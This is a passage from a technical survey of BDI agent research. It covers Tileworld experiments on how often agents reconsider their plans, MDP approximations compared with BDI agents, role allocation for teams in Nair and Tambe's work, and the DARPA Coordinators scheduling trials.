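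Most later experiments use a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. It moves one square at a time in any of eight directions, always knows where the holes are, and plans a route to one hole at a time. The agent's effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score it could in principle have reached. Dynamism is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes.

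Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 world steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. If the agent filled none, about four holes would exist at any time. At a dynamism of 1, a hole lasted for hundreds of the agent's moves, and the agent could reach any square within 19 moves. At a dynamism of 80, a hole lasted for only 3 to 12 moves, so many vanished before the agent could reach them.

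### Bold and cautious agents

A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared the two in 1991, using agents built on dMARS, a BDI system of the PRS family. Parsons and Simari (2003) summarise the results in *On the Problem of Comparing Two Models for Rational Decision Making*. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering goals that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

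Planning time matters as much as the rate of change. Schut and Wooldridge made their agents pause for 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps for each plan they built, and ran each setting 25 times for 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. When each plan took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most. Suppose a hole is ten squares away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 steps. The cautious agent plans before every move and needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 steps. At a dynamism of 20, a hole lasts for 12 to 48 of the agent's steps, so the cautious agent can never reach this one in time, while the bold agent usually can.

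The bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds is odd when planning takes no time, because a cautious agent can then lose only by changing to a worse plan. Schut and Wooldridge explain the lead by the intuition that it is better to keep a plan when little is likely to change. A more likely explanation is that both agents choose goals by heading for the nearest hole, which is sometimes a bad choice, and the cautious agent applies this rule more often.

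In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel, build stockpiles of tiles and match the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived. The most committed agent scored higher at every rate of change. Pollack calls the difference "not enormous", though it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

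The advantage grew with the rate of change, peaked, and then shrank. In a slow world there are few new options to filter out and enough time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more each time it stops to deliberate. But it also misses more good opportunities by ignoring new options, and eventually these losses offset much of the benefit of saving time. In the fastest world both agents scored very poorly. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point, increasing commitment no longer helped and reducing it no longer hurt.

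Pollack found no rate of change at which less committed agents outperformed more committed ones, whereas Kinny and Georgeff did. Differences in how long the agents took to deliberate may explain this. Pollack's least committed agent interrupted its work to deliberate about a complicated set of goals, which makes it more like Schut and Wooldridge's slow planners than their agents that plan instantly. The researchers also measured change on different scales, and the fastest rate in each experiment depends on where they stopped.

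### An agent that decides when to reconsider

A designer who knows how fast the world changes and how long planning takes can choose a fixed level of commitment. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to choose for itself during the run. They used an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as another action with an expected value. The agent's default action is the next step of its plan. It deliberates only if the expected improvement from a revised plan exceeds the value of the time spent deliberating.

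Exact values would take too long to compute, so the Tileworld agent uses a rough rule. It reconsiders when

$$\text{distance to its hole}\;>\;\frac{\text{average distance to a square}}{\text{estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated}}$$

The right side is a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent is 7 squares from its goal. With one new hole it keeps going, since 7 is less than 10. With two, the estimate falls to 5 and it reconsiders. The closer the agent is to its goal, the more new holes it takes to make it reconsider.

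When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score came very close to the bold agent's. It made far fewer moves, which matters if movement uses fuel but not if only filled holes count. It also became less committed as planning time increased. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a long planning pause, so an agent should replan sooner. This is a little surprising, because slow planning is usually a reason to plan less.

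The agent needs to know how often holes appear, which the designer supplied, so the rule requires a small part of the modelling that plan interpreters otherwise avoid. Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons later used a Markov decision process to optimise the choice between reconsidering and acting. Philosophers still debate the principle. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* criticises accounts that treat reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning, and proposes that agents compare the individual factors behind their preferences.

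### How far from optimal?

These experiments compared BDI agents only with one another, so they couldn't show how far the best of them fell short of the optimal reward. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons tried to measure this gap by solving Tileworld as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is the single-agent relative of the Dec-POMDP, and its agent always sees the full state. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, gives each state a provisional value and repeatedly updates it from the rewards and the values of the states that can follow. When the values settle, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value in each state.

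The difficulty is the number of states. On a grid with *n* squares on each side, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. Simari and Parsons found that direct solution was limited to grids of *n* = 4 or 5. On larger grids they needed approximations, the simplest of which lets the agent know about only its *k* nearest holes. The table compares the full number of states with the numbers for one and three nearest holes.

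| Grid | All holes | Nearest hole only | Three nearest holes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 | 81 | 1,161 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 | 256 | 11,136 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 | 625 | 65,625 |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 2,401 | 962,801 |
| 20 × 20 | about 10¹²³ | 160,000 | 4,266,800,000 |

If the agent knows only the three nearest holes, the 7 × 7 grid has slightly fewer states than the full 4 × 4 grid, which was solvable, but the agent loses some foresight. Suppose it stands in the middle of the grid with one hole two squares to the northwest and another two squares to the southeast, and the northwestern hole is close to a group of others. An agent that knows only the nearest hole has to pick at random between the two. An agent that knows three will see one of the group and go northwest. But if four holes are equally near, even this agent may not know which has the most neighbours.

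Simari and Parsons tried to fix this by giving each hole a density score, the sum of the other holes' rewards, each divided by its distance from the hole being scored. With a reward of 1 per hole, a hole whose neighbours are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 squares away scores about 2.42, and one whose neighbours are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 squares away scores about 1.42. The extra information made the agents perform worse, and the researchers don't establish why. Parsons and Simari had already shown on paper that a preference for dense areas can lead an agent to pass up a good hole close by.

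The other approximation, the moving window, overlaps four solved 4 × 4 grids to form a 7 × 7 square centred on the agent. Each grid's solution gives a move and its expected value, and the agent takes the move with the highest value. This requires little more computation than solving one 4 × 4 grid, but the agent sees only three squares in each direction.

For comparison, Simari and Parsons used an adaptive BDI agent that Schut had written in JACK, a commercial BDI language. This agent already used decision theory to choose when to reconsider, so the experiment compared two ways of choosing where to go more than it compared agents with and without decision theory. Simari and Parsons ran every agent 20 times at each rate of change.

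On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, usually the one with three holes, beat the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On the 20 × 20 grid the result reversed. A BDI agent that paused for 2 steps to plan did far better than the moving window and the three-hole approximation when the world changed slowly, and it was never worse at any speed. At the fastest rates of change the scores were close, because holes vanished before any agent could reach them and the BDI agent lost time planning.

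### What reverses the result

The reversal occurs because the BDI agent on the large grid sees all 400 squares, while the moving window covers at most 49. If holes appeared at the rates Schut and Wooldridge used, with about four present at a time and spread evenly, the window would contain no hole about 59% of the time. The agent using the window would then have no reason to prefer any direction, while the BDI agent would walk to the nearest hole. The two approximations also scored almost the same, which fits the view that limited sight held both back.

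The optimiser won on the small grid for a different reason. It could plan beyond the next hole, while the BDI agent planned for one hole at a time. That limit is a simplification in this Tileworld, not a requirement of BDI. A programmer could give the agent a plan for visiting several holes in a good order. This would probably narrow the gap on the 7 × 7 grid, though the failure of the density score shows that a sensible rule of thumb may not help.

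Simari and Parsons call the work preliminary and their approximations "somewhat crude". They say that they need more runs to establish that the three-hole version is the best, and that it is unclear what would happen with better solvers in larger worlds. They report no test of statistical significance, and 20 runs per setting is not many, given that Pollack could not, with 51 runs, separate the most and least committed agents in the slowest world. They tested only two grid sizes, so the crossover for these programs lies somewhere between 7 × 7 and 20 × 20. A better approximation or a better BDI plan would move it.

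Faster computers alone would increase the feasible grid size very little. A table with four bytes per state takes 3.4 gigabytes for the 5 × 5 grid, which now fits on a laptop, but 9.9 terabytes for the 6 × 6 grid and about 110 petabytes for the 7 × 7 grid.

Online planners avoid the table by starting from the current state, simulating possible futures for the time available and choosing the next move, so they never need values for most states. This should help a great deal in Tileworld. With four holes, there are only 24 orders in which to visit them, and a program could compare the travel times of all 24 almost instantly. It would see the whole grid, as the BDI agent does, but would also look beyond the next hole. The 2004 result therefore gives little reason to expect optimisation to lose on a 20 × 20 grid today, and is better evidence of how much hiding most of the grid harms an optimiser's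 performance.

Online planning also brings back the problem that commitment was meant to solve, because the holes move while the agent is thinking. Simari and Parsons's MDP agents looked up their actions and never paused. van Zee and Icard, in *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*, treat Tileworld as a changing MDP in which the agent must choose at each point whether to think or act. Rens and Moodley (2016), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, combine the two traditions in an agent that generates reward-maximising courses of action online and uses BDI methods to manage its several goals. A fair test of where the crossover now lies would have to count each agent's thinking time against it, as Schut and Wooldridge did.

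### Translating policies into plans and back

Every BDI agent's behaviour amounts to a policy, so it should be possible to translate between the two. Simari and Parsons (2006) worked out how in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*. They use "intention" for a state the agent has committed to reaching, and "i-plan" for a sequence of actions that leads there from a particular starting state.

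The procedure for turning a policy into an i-plan follows the policy from the agent's current state, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome. It stops at a state with a higher value than the states around it. That state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the i-plan. Continuing from there gives the next intention. Simari and Parsons say that an i-plan obeys a policy if both prescribe the same action in every state the agent expects to pass through.

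They prove that a BDI agent's i-plans obey an optimal policy if the agent always picks the best intention and the best i-plan for it, and if both methods break ties the same way. This holds when actions always succeed, when they may fail, and when the agent can't see the full state and works with probabilities instead. They conclude that the BDI model "is not inherently sub-optimal", and that BDI agents fall short in practice because people write plans from domain knowledge rather than from an optimal policy.

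The condition that the agent picks the best i-plan is hard to meet when actions may fail or have several outcomes. In an invented example, action *a* earns 6 for certain. Action *b* leads with equal probability to a state where turning left earns 10 or to a state where turning right earns 10, and the wrong turn earns nothing. An agent following the optimal policy chooses *b*, observes which state it has reached, makes the correct turn and earns 10. A fixed sequence such as "*b*, then left" earns 5 on average, so an agent that compares only fixed sequences will choose *a*. To follow the optimal policy, the agent must value *b* on the assumption that it can change its plan after seeing the result. Simari and Parsons see a related difficulty in that a standard BDI agent chooses its goal before working out how likely it is to reach it.

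Obeying a policy also doesn't guarantee the same reward. If a plan has ten moves and each works 90% of the time, the agent stays on the expected path in only 35% of runs. In the other runs, its reward depends on how and when it replans, whereas the policy already contains an action for every state the agent might stray into.

The translation from plans to a policy places rewards along the path. If an i-plan is worth 1 and passes through three states, those states get the values 1, 2 and 3 in order, and all others get 0. An agent that moves towards higher values will follow the plan. Value iteration then spreads the values to the remaining states, which gives an agent off the path some guidance. Simari and Parsons point out that a designer can stop this process early. At worst, an agent that strays takes the shortest way back to the path, even if another route to the goal would be better.

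For several i-plans, the numbering continues from one plan to the next. Two plans of three steps, each worth 1, get the values 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, so an agent that has left both paths may head for the second only because it comes later in the list. Two plans can also prescribe different moves in the same state. A BDI agent handles this easily because it knows which goal it is pursuing, but a policy that depends only on the state of the world can prescribe only one move in each state. Preserving the behaviour would require adding the agent's current intention to the state, which makes the problem larger.

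Simari and Parsons recognise that a policy made from a few i-plans describes the agent at only one moment, and may be invalid once the agent changes its intention. A complete translation would work out what the agent would intend in every state, which takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. They describe the mapping as mainly of theoretical interest.

Simari and Parsons suggest a more practical use at a coarser level. A BDI plan for crossing a building might specify only which rooms to pass through, grouping many positions into one step. An optimiser could then work out how to move within each room, a much smaller problem than the whole building. The human-written plan would supply the grouping, which researchers on large MDPs otherwise have to find another way. In 2006 they had not yet tested this idea.

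### From one agent to a team

With a second agent, the optimiser has to consider 128 times as many combinations of state and action. On the 4 × 4 grid, each agent can be in any of 16 positions and the holes can be arranged in 65,536 ways, which gives 16,777,216 states. Each agent has 8 moves, so there are 64 joint actions and about 1.07 billion combinations of state and joint action. This assumes that both agents see the whole grid. If each saw only the squares around it, the task would become a Dec-POMDP, which is harder.

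Adding a second BDI agent only requires another copy of the program, but the copies may interfere with each other. Suppose two agents stand together, with one hole 5 squares to the west and another 6 squares to the east. If each heads for the nearest hole, both go west, filling that hole at step 5 and the eastern one at step 16, if it still exists. If they split up, they fill both by step 6. The single-agent experiments could not show this loss, which may be larger than anything an agent gains by choosing the right moment to reconsider.

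Schut and Wooldridge note that commitment usually refers to the trade-off between deliberating and acting for a single agent, but to a "pledge" to carry out an action in work on several agents. If one agent goes east because its partner is going west, the choice is good partly because the partner keeps going. A partner that turns round for a new hole may improve its own prospects but leave the western hole unfilled. The adaptive agent's rule counts only the agent's own distance and thinking time, so in a team it would probably reconsider too readily unless the designer added the loss to teammates or the resources needed to warn them.

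The finding about thinking time probably carries over best to teams, since each member still has to decide while the world changes. The scores are much less transferable. At a rate of change where a single agent benefits from caution, a team may do better to keep its commitments, and single-agent Tileworld cannot measure this difference.

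## Simulation: plans written by people, choices made by optimisation

In Nair and Tambe's experiments on whole teams, people write the team plan but leave an optimiser to decide which agents fill which roles. In the cargo mission, the optimiser decides how many helicopters scout each path. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues explain this division of work in *Conflicts in teamwork* (2005). People can write BDI plans for large teams but have no tools for calculating how well those plans will perform. Distributed POMDPs can be used to calculate this, but algorithms that search for good joint policies could not yet be used to build large teams.

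### A plan with one decision left open

Nair and Tambe start from a team-oriented program, a team plan that assigns a hierarchy of roles to a hierarchy of plans and leaves coordination to the interpreter. Links between plans determine when a plan has succeeded or failed. In the cargo mission, an OR link connects the three plans for scouting a path, so one cleared path is enough. An AND link joins the scouting to the transports' plan to wait at base. If all three scouting plans fail, the waiting plan becomes irrelevant and the transports stop waiting.

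Such a program gives a developer little help in choosing between one scout and three. To calculate the difference, Nair and Tambe model the task as a role-based multiagent team decision problem (RMTDP), a Dec-POMDP with a list of roles and two kinds of action. Role-taking actions change an agent's role, as when a transport joins a scouting party. The others are those each role allows, such as "wait" or "move forward" for a transport. The state includes every agent's current role, but each agent sees only its own.

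In the cargo model, a scout has a 10% chance of crashing at each step on the longest path, 15% on the middle one and 20% on the shortest. A transport always crashes on unscouted ground and never on scouted ground. A transport at base detects a scout's crash 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the path.

Finding the best rule for taking roles is still NEXP-complete in general, even when the plan fixes what each role does. Nair and Tambe prove this by taking an arbitrary Dec-POMDP and creating one role for each action, with that action as the role's only behaviour. Choosing a role is then the same as choosing an action, so a program that could solve every role problem could solve every Dec-POMDP.

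They avoid this difficulty by leaving even fewer choices to the optimiser. In the cargo mission, it assigns roles only at take-off. STEAM's rule decides all later replacements by having an agent take over a failed teammate's role if that role is critical and its own is not. The optimiser therefore chooses among only 84 ways of dividing six helicopters among roles, or 286 ways of dividing ten.

### How the plan speeds up the search

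With so few options, most of the computing time goes into scoring each one. The optimiser has to add up the rewards of every way the mission could unfold, and the obvious method follows each agent's full observation history. If |*S*| is the number of states, |Ω| the number of joint observations and *T* the horizon, the work grows as

$$|S|^2\,|\Omega|^{\,T+1}.$$

The BDI program makes a shortcut possible, because its agents choose actions from their current beliefs and not from their histories. Let |Ψᵢ| be the largest number of different sets of beliefs that agent *i* could hold at any step. Scoring by beliefs then takes work proportional to

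$$|S|^2\,|\Omega|\,\bigl(|\Psi_1|\cdots|\Psi_n|\bigr)\,T,$$

multiplied by the cost of one belief update. The horizon is now a factor instead of an exponent. If all that matters to a transport is whether the last scout has crashed, for example, the 59,049 histories it could have after ten steps with three possible observations each collapse into two beliefs. The saving disappears if the program stores every observation as a separate belief, but practical BDI programs seldom do.

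The two hierarchies also let the optimiser discard allocations without scoring them. It first groups the 84 allocations by the total number of scouts. The groups for zero to six scouts contain 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28 allocations. The plan divides the mission into three stages, which are scouting, transport and the flight of the remaining scouts. For each group, the optimiser finds the highest reward that any allocation could earn in each stage if the stage began in the most favourable situation possible. The sum of these three figures is an upper bound on the reward of every allocation in the group.

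The optimiser then uses branch and bound, which scores the most promising group in full and discards any group whose upper bound is below the best score found. In Nair and Tambe's example, the most promising group has one scout, and its best allocation scores 1,500.12. This exceeds the upper bounds of several other groups, which rules out 65 of the 84 allocations. The optimiser next scores the six allocations with two scouts, and the best of these exceeds the upper bounds of all the remaining groups. This allocation, with two scouts on the longest path and four transports, is therefore the best overall, and the optimiser finds it after scoring only nine allocations in full.

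Another shortcut is to calculate the upper bounds as if no helicopter could crash. This removes most of the branching and is valid as long as crashes never increase the reward. The table shows how much time each technique saved compared with the one before it.

| Technique | Test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---:|
| Scoring by beliefs instead of histories | 7 helicopters | 12-fold |
| Branch and bound | 8 helicopters | 16-fold |
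| Upper bounds that ignore crashes | 10 helicopters | 47-fold |
| Branch and bound | 5 fire engines and 4 ambulances | 29-fold |

The helicopter figures come from different team sizes, so their product, about 9,000, is only a rough estimate of the combined saving. Without any of the techniques, the program could not finish within a day for more than seven helicopters. Most work on distributed POMDPs at the time stopped at two agents, so handling ten helicopters was a large step. But the comparison overstates the hybrid's advantage, because it chose among 286 allocations while other solvers searched for complete policies.

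### What better roles were worth

To test whether the calculation improves decisions, Nair and Tambe compared its allocations with those from two other methods. One, constraint optimisation, adds up a fixed value for each agent in each role and ignores the risk of crashes. The other, a version of their own model, includes crashes but assumes every agent sees everything.

With six helicopters, constraint optimisation assigned one scout to the shortest and most dangerous path. The model with perfect sight assigned two scouts to the safest path. The full model added a third scout on the middle path, to cover cases where scouts crash and the transports don't notice. Its allocation got the most transports to their destination, followed by that of the model with perfect sight. The original mission simulator was no longer accessible, so these scores come from the RMTDP itself. The full model was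 therefore certain to score at least as well as the others, and the test shows only how large its advantage was.

A second test used RoboCupRescue, a disaster simulator that other researchers had built for a competition. This is better evidence, because the simulator is separate from the optimiser's model. Two fires break out in a city, with five civilians split between them. Five fire engines start from three stations, and five ambulances wait at one centre. The ambulances can't rescue anybody until the engines have put out the fire. The team assigns the engines first, then divides the ambulances once the engines report how many civilians are at each fire. By Nair and Tambe's formula, there are 18 ways to divide the engines and 46,656 rules for dividing the ambulances, which makes 839,808 combinations.

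They compared the optimiser's choices with those of three people and of RescueISI, their own entry in the 2001 competition, which had come third. In one setting, four civilians were at fire 1 in 80% of cases and at fire 2 in the rest. Over 20 runs, an average of 1.54 civilians died under the optimiser's allocation, 1.98 under the version that assumed perfect sight and 3.52 under RescueISI.

The allocations for the common case explain the difference. The optimiser sent three ambulances to the four civilians at fire 1 and two to the single civilian at fire 2. All three people sent four ambulances to fire 1 and one to fire 2, one for each civilian, but a lone ambulance could not save the civilian at fire 2. One of the three also sent four of the five engines to fire 1, and fire 2 spread through the city. RescueISI sent every ambulance to the nearest civilian, so all four civilians at fire 1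 died. The version that assumed perfect sight made the same choices as one of the people.

In the other setting, the civilians were divided so that fire 1 was equally likely to have one, two, three or four of them. The optimiser's allocation led to an average of 1.95 deaths over 40 runs. One person's allocation led to 2.55, and another's came close to the optimiser's result. Building damage was almost the same for all the allocations, though slightly lower for those made by people.

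Nair and Tambe report statistically significant differences in deaths between the optimiser and the people. Their test treats simulator runs as the sample, so it shows that luck in the simulator doesn't explain why one allocation beat another. But three people's allocations are little evidence of how people in general would do. All three were researchers at the same university who knew RoboCupRescue and had as much time as they wanted. An experienced dispatcher who had seen a few runs might have learned not to send a lone ambulance.

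The software opponents were also rather weak. RescueISI reacted to whatever was nearest, and constraint optimisation used values that Nair and Tambe chose themselves. A human planner's rule of thumb, such as "never send one vehicle alone", would have been a harder test, because it is easy to add to a BDI plan and might have achieved much of the same gain.

A more basic limit is that the optimiser can't improve anything the plan has fixed. In the cargo mission, the plan keeps a transport at base until it learns that a path is clear. In the example with two helicopters and a radar, a transport could have saved five steps without communication by working out when the radar must be gone. If the cargo mission allows a similar saving, this optimiser can't find it. It is also unknown how far the best allocation falls short of the best joint policy, since Nair and Tambe compared allocations only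 with one another.

### How wrong the model can be

Nair and Tambe tested how much wrong probabilities matter by putting errors into the model. The optimiser chose an allocation using the wrong probabilities, and they scored it using the correct ones.

With six helicopters and the correct model, an average of 3.498 transports arrived. This did not change when the model's crash rate for the safest path was between 15% too low and 10% too high. Outside that range, the optimiser sent too few scouts when the rate was too low and too many when it was too high. With the rate 25% too high, an average of 2.554 transports arrived, compared with 1.997 for constraint optimisation. Errors of 5% to 10% in the model's other numbers were generally harmless.

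Nair and Tambe correctly conclude that the model doesn't need to be exact, but the margins are narrower than they sound because the percentages are relative. A 25% error in a crash rate of 10% means using 12.5%, which removes 63% of the advantage over constraint optimisation. A team would need to observe about 3,500 steps of scouting to estimate a 10% rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A simulator can supply that many, but a real campaign hardly could.

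An average of 3.498 arrivals also requires at least four transports, so the best allocation in this test had at most two scouts, whereas the best in the earlier comparison had three. The two tests apparently used different settings, so the results of one may not hold for the other.

The rescue model was more sensitive to errors. When it overstated the chance of fire spreading by 20% or more, the optimiser concentrated its engines on one fire, and as many civilians died as under the reactive team, RescueISI. An overestimate of 15% or more in how fast the civilians' health declined had the same effect. Understating the spread of fire changed nothing. A modeller who is unsure of such a number could run the optimiser with several plausible values and choose an allocation that does tolerably well under all of them, though Nair and Tambe did not test this.

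### The Coordinators trials

Nair and Tambe's optimiser finishes running before the mission starts. The Coordinators program tested optimisation during the mission and on much larger teams. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the program to build software that helps units in the field adapt their plans when circumstances change.

In *Criticality Metrics for Distributed Plan and Schedule Management* (Maheswaran and Szekely, 2008), a team receives a tree of tasks. The leaves are activities, each belonging to one agent, with uncertain duration and quality and often a deadline. Each task above them combines the qualities of its parts. It may need all of them, need any one, add them up, or count only those that start together. The top task's quality is the joint reward. An activity may also enable, disable, help or hinder another elsewhere in the tree. Each agent sees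 only its own part of the tree and gets an initial schedule from a central program.

One example shows how a small failure spreads. Four colleagues, A to D, have to run an experiment, analyse it and hold a review meeting. A's experiment fails, so B repeats it on different hardware. This takes so long that B can't finish the analysis before the deadline. C can do the analysis faster, but then misses the nine o'clock meeting, so C and D must switch to the four o'clock meeting.

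None of the competing systems was a full BDI system, but the task tree serves much the same purpose as a library of team plans with a reward function attached. The question was how agents should use it.

#### Three designs

One team, led by Honeywell, gave each agent a Markov decision process. *Coordination of Highly Contingent Plans* (Musliner, Durfee and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the idea with three activities. A yields 10 or nothing and B yields 8 or nothing, both with even odds, while C always yields 2. The agent has time either for A alone or for both B and C. An agent that compares single activities starts A, which yields 5 on average, while an agent that looks ahead does B and C, which together yield 6 on average.

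The number of possible futures grows very fast with the number of activities. If every activity has two possible qualities and two possible durations, ten activities in a fixed order can turn out in 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways. The Honeywell agent therefore explores only the futures that seem likely under a good policy, and stops when it's time to act. It uses a quick greedy search to estimate the value of what lies beyond the futures it has explored. If events take it outside those futures, it makes greedy choices.

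Each agent models only its own work, so the agents exchange commitments. Suppose A's task enables B's. The two agree on a time, A's model gains a reward for finishing by then, and B's model gains an activity that represents A's promise. Musliner and colleagues accept a small chance of breaking a commitment, because doing so can raise the expected quality.

Another team kept a flexible schedule, with a range of possible start times for each activity, and let agents negotiate changes. It planned with expected values. Maheswaran and Szekely point out that this can be misleading, because an activity that lasts either 1 or 11 seconds appears in the schedule as lasting 6 seconds, which never happens.

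Maheswaran and Szekely's own system, CSC, makes only simple changes to the schedule. For example, an idle agent may start an extra activity, but it drops the activity as soon as something on the original schedule is due. It chooses the activity using numbers that the agents calculate from the task tree and pass to their neighbours.

The most important of these, the backbone value, estimates the probability that the whole mission fails if a given activity fails. Suppose a mission needs all three of its tasks. Task 1 needs any one of three activities, so each has a backbone value of 1/3. If two fail, the value of the third rises to 1. Task 2 is similar, but one of its activities also enables a required activity in task 3. The enabling activity therefore has a value of 1 from the start, so the agent that owns it can treat it as essential even without access to the reason. A similar value identifies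 activities whose *success* would make the mission fail by disabling something essential.

#### Results

An outside organisation, with help from two designers of the original task language, generated 448 scenarios with 25 to 100 agents and task trees of up to 13,662 nodes. Every team also submitted 64 scenarios that suited its own approach. The table gives average scores, with the best score in each scenario counted as 100. Maheswaran and Szekely added random insertion for comparison. It is an agent that fills idle time with a randomly chosen activity.

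| System | Independent scenarios | CSC team's scenarios | Scheduling team's scenarios | MDP team's scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CSC | 98 | 100 | 84 | 24 |
| Flexible schedule | 80 | 0 | 70 | 17 |
| Random insertion | 77 | 0 | 49 | 14 |
| MDP agents | 56 | 0 | 31 | 88 |

Agents that only followed the initial schedule scored 38. CSC had the best score in 436 of the 448 independent scenarios. The MDP agents did worse than agents that filled their spare time at random, even though the MDP method explicitly maximises expected reward.

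The MDP agents' score also varied widely between groups of scenarios. It was 97 in a group with circular links between tasks and 13 in a group called "Contingent", where random insertion scored 86. The averages in the first column match the 13 groups with up to 70 agents. In the remaining group, with 100 agents, the MDP agents scored 96 and the schedulers 94, so MDPs do not always fail on large teams.

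Maheswaran, Szekely and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability & Criticality Metrics for Coordination in Complex Environments*, blame the MDP agents' approximations. The agents updated their picture of their teammates too rarely, and their greedy estimates missed distant consequences. In these task trees, one late activity can reduce a whole branch to zero, so an estimate that is roughly right on average can still lead to a disastrous change. Random insertion avoids many such disasters because it can't delay anything on the schedule.

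Further tests support this explanation. A central solver with complete information and unlimited time for each decision scored below CSC's insertion rule in every group but one. It planned with expected durations and qualities, and the extra information and time did not make up for this poor approximation. Without the initial schedule, the score for random insertion fell from 77 to 48, while the score for CSC's insertion rule fell only from 97 to 96.

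Looking ahead helped in the MDP team's own scenarios, where the MDP agents scored 88 and CSC scored 24. These scenarios were small, with 12 agents, and contained sequences of gambles within one agent's work, so the agent could explore every possible future. The result resembles the reversal in Tileworld, where the optimiser won on the small grid and lost on the large one.

The winning team wrote the published analysis, so its explanation of why its rivals lost deserves more caution than the scores. The scores are relative to the best system in each scenario, not to the best possible reward, and they come from particular programs from about 2007. In the simulations with 100 agents, the hardware let the whole team send only 25 to 65 messages per second, or one message per agent every 1.5 to 4 seconds, while several activities might finish each second.

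#### Strategy from people

DARPA then moved to field exercises with real people in simulated disasters, first in Rome, New York, and later in Herndon, Virginia. *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains* (Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules. Eight people in the field and two at a command post had to rescue casualties and repair gas, water and power stations. One team had only radios, and the other had radios and tablet computers running the CSC agents.

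Much of the uncertainty could not go into a probabilistic model. The organisers told the teams the probability that each repair would fail, but gave only ranges for travel times and numbers of casualties. For other events, such as a blocked road or an injured rescuer, the teams knew what might happen but had little or no idea how likely it was. To write a Dec-POMDP, a team would have had to invent most of the probabilities.

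The CSC team soon concluded that its generic system, which had clearly won the simulated trials, could not match a strategy that people devised in an hour. It therefore let people write the strategy as an ordered list of which group goes to which site, what it may do there, and when it moves on. For example, a medic and a surveyor might each have to rescue two critically injured people at site 4 before helping anybody else. The agents worked out the rest, including who performed which repair and when to release members the group no longer needed.

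For repairs, one agent spent up to five seconds using the known failure rates to simulate random ways of sharing out the work, then kept the policy that left people idle for the least time. This resembles Nair and Tambe's division of labour, in which the human plan breaks a large problem into parts that a program can optimise, but here people choose the roles and the program chooses the actions.

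In Rome, using a simpler strategy language, the CSC team lost two of three scenarios to the radio team, but it won in Herndon. In simulations of the three Herndon scenarios, scores were 5.8%, 8.4% and 24.8% higher with the full repair and rescue programs than with simple random and greedy rules in their place.

The team also simulated nine standard strategies, which differed in how many clinics to repair and how many subteams to form. In the first two scenarios, 11 of the 12 combinations that repaired a clinic beat the radio team's actual score. This suggests that much of the gain came from carrying out a strategy efficiently. However, the strategy the team had written for the field beat all the standard ones, mostly because it specified which jobs to skip.

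*Distributed Scheduling Agents for Disaster Response* similarly reports that the performance of the scheduling team's agents in the field exercise depended heavily on strong strategic guidance at the start. Five exercises are too few to measure the benefit precisely. They also took a lot of work, since the CSC team worked on its system for 18 months and had to write the repair and rescue programs specially.

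### Looking ahead inside the interpreter

A BDI agent can also search while it runs, without a complete model of the task. The basic interpreter doesn't check whether the agent's intentions interfere with each other, and a growing number of papers use simulation to decide which intention to advance next.

The search needs a representation of what the agent might do, usually a goal-plan tree, which *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes. The root is an event or goal, its children are the plans that could handle it, and each plan's children are its actions and subgoals. Each subgoal has plans of its own. One run of the program follows one path through the tree. An agent with several intentions has several trees and must choose how to interleave their steps.

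Suppose a helicopter has to deliver a crate and a medical kit from a depot to Y, with fuel for one trip. Each plan has the steps "fly to the depot", "load" and "fly to Y". If the agent completes one plan before starting the other, it runs out of fuel after one delivery. It can achieve both goals by loading both items before leaving the depot, but this requires interleaving the steps of the two plans. There are 252 ways to interleave two plans of five steps and 756,756 ways to interleave three.

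*Action-level intention selection for BDI agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) uses Monte Carlo tree search for this, a method that became well known through programs that play Go. In each cycle, the agent does roughly the following before executing a step.

1. It starts from the current situation and follows the most promising sequence of steps it has tried so far.
2. It adds a step that it has not yet tried at that point.
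3. It completes the remaining intentions by making random choices in simulation and notes which goals it would achieve.
4. It uses the result to update its estimate of every step on the path, and repeats the process until its simulation budget runs out.
5. It executes the step that looks best, and searches again in the next cycle.

Earlier methods scheduled whole plans as units. Yao and Logan tested their method in increasingly difficult scenarios, in both static and changing environments. Their agents achieved more goals than agents using the earlier methods, and the time at which they achieved each goal varied less.

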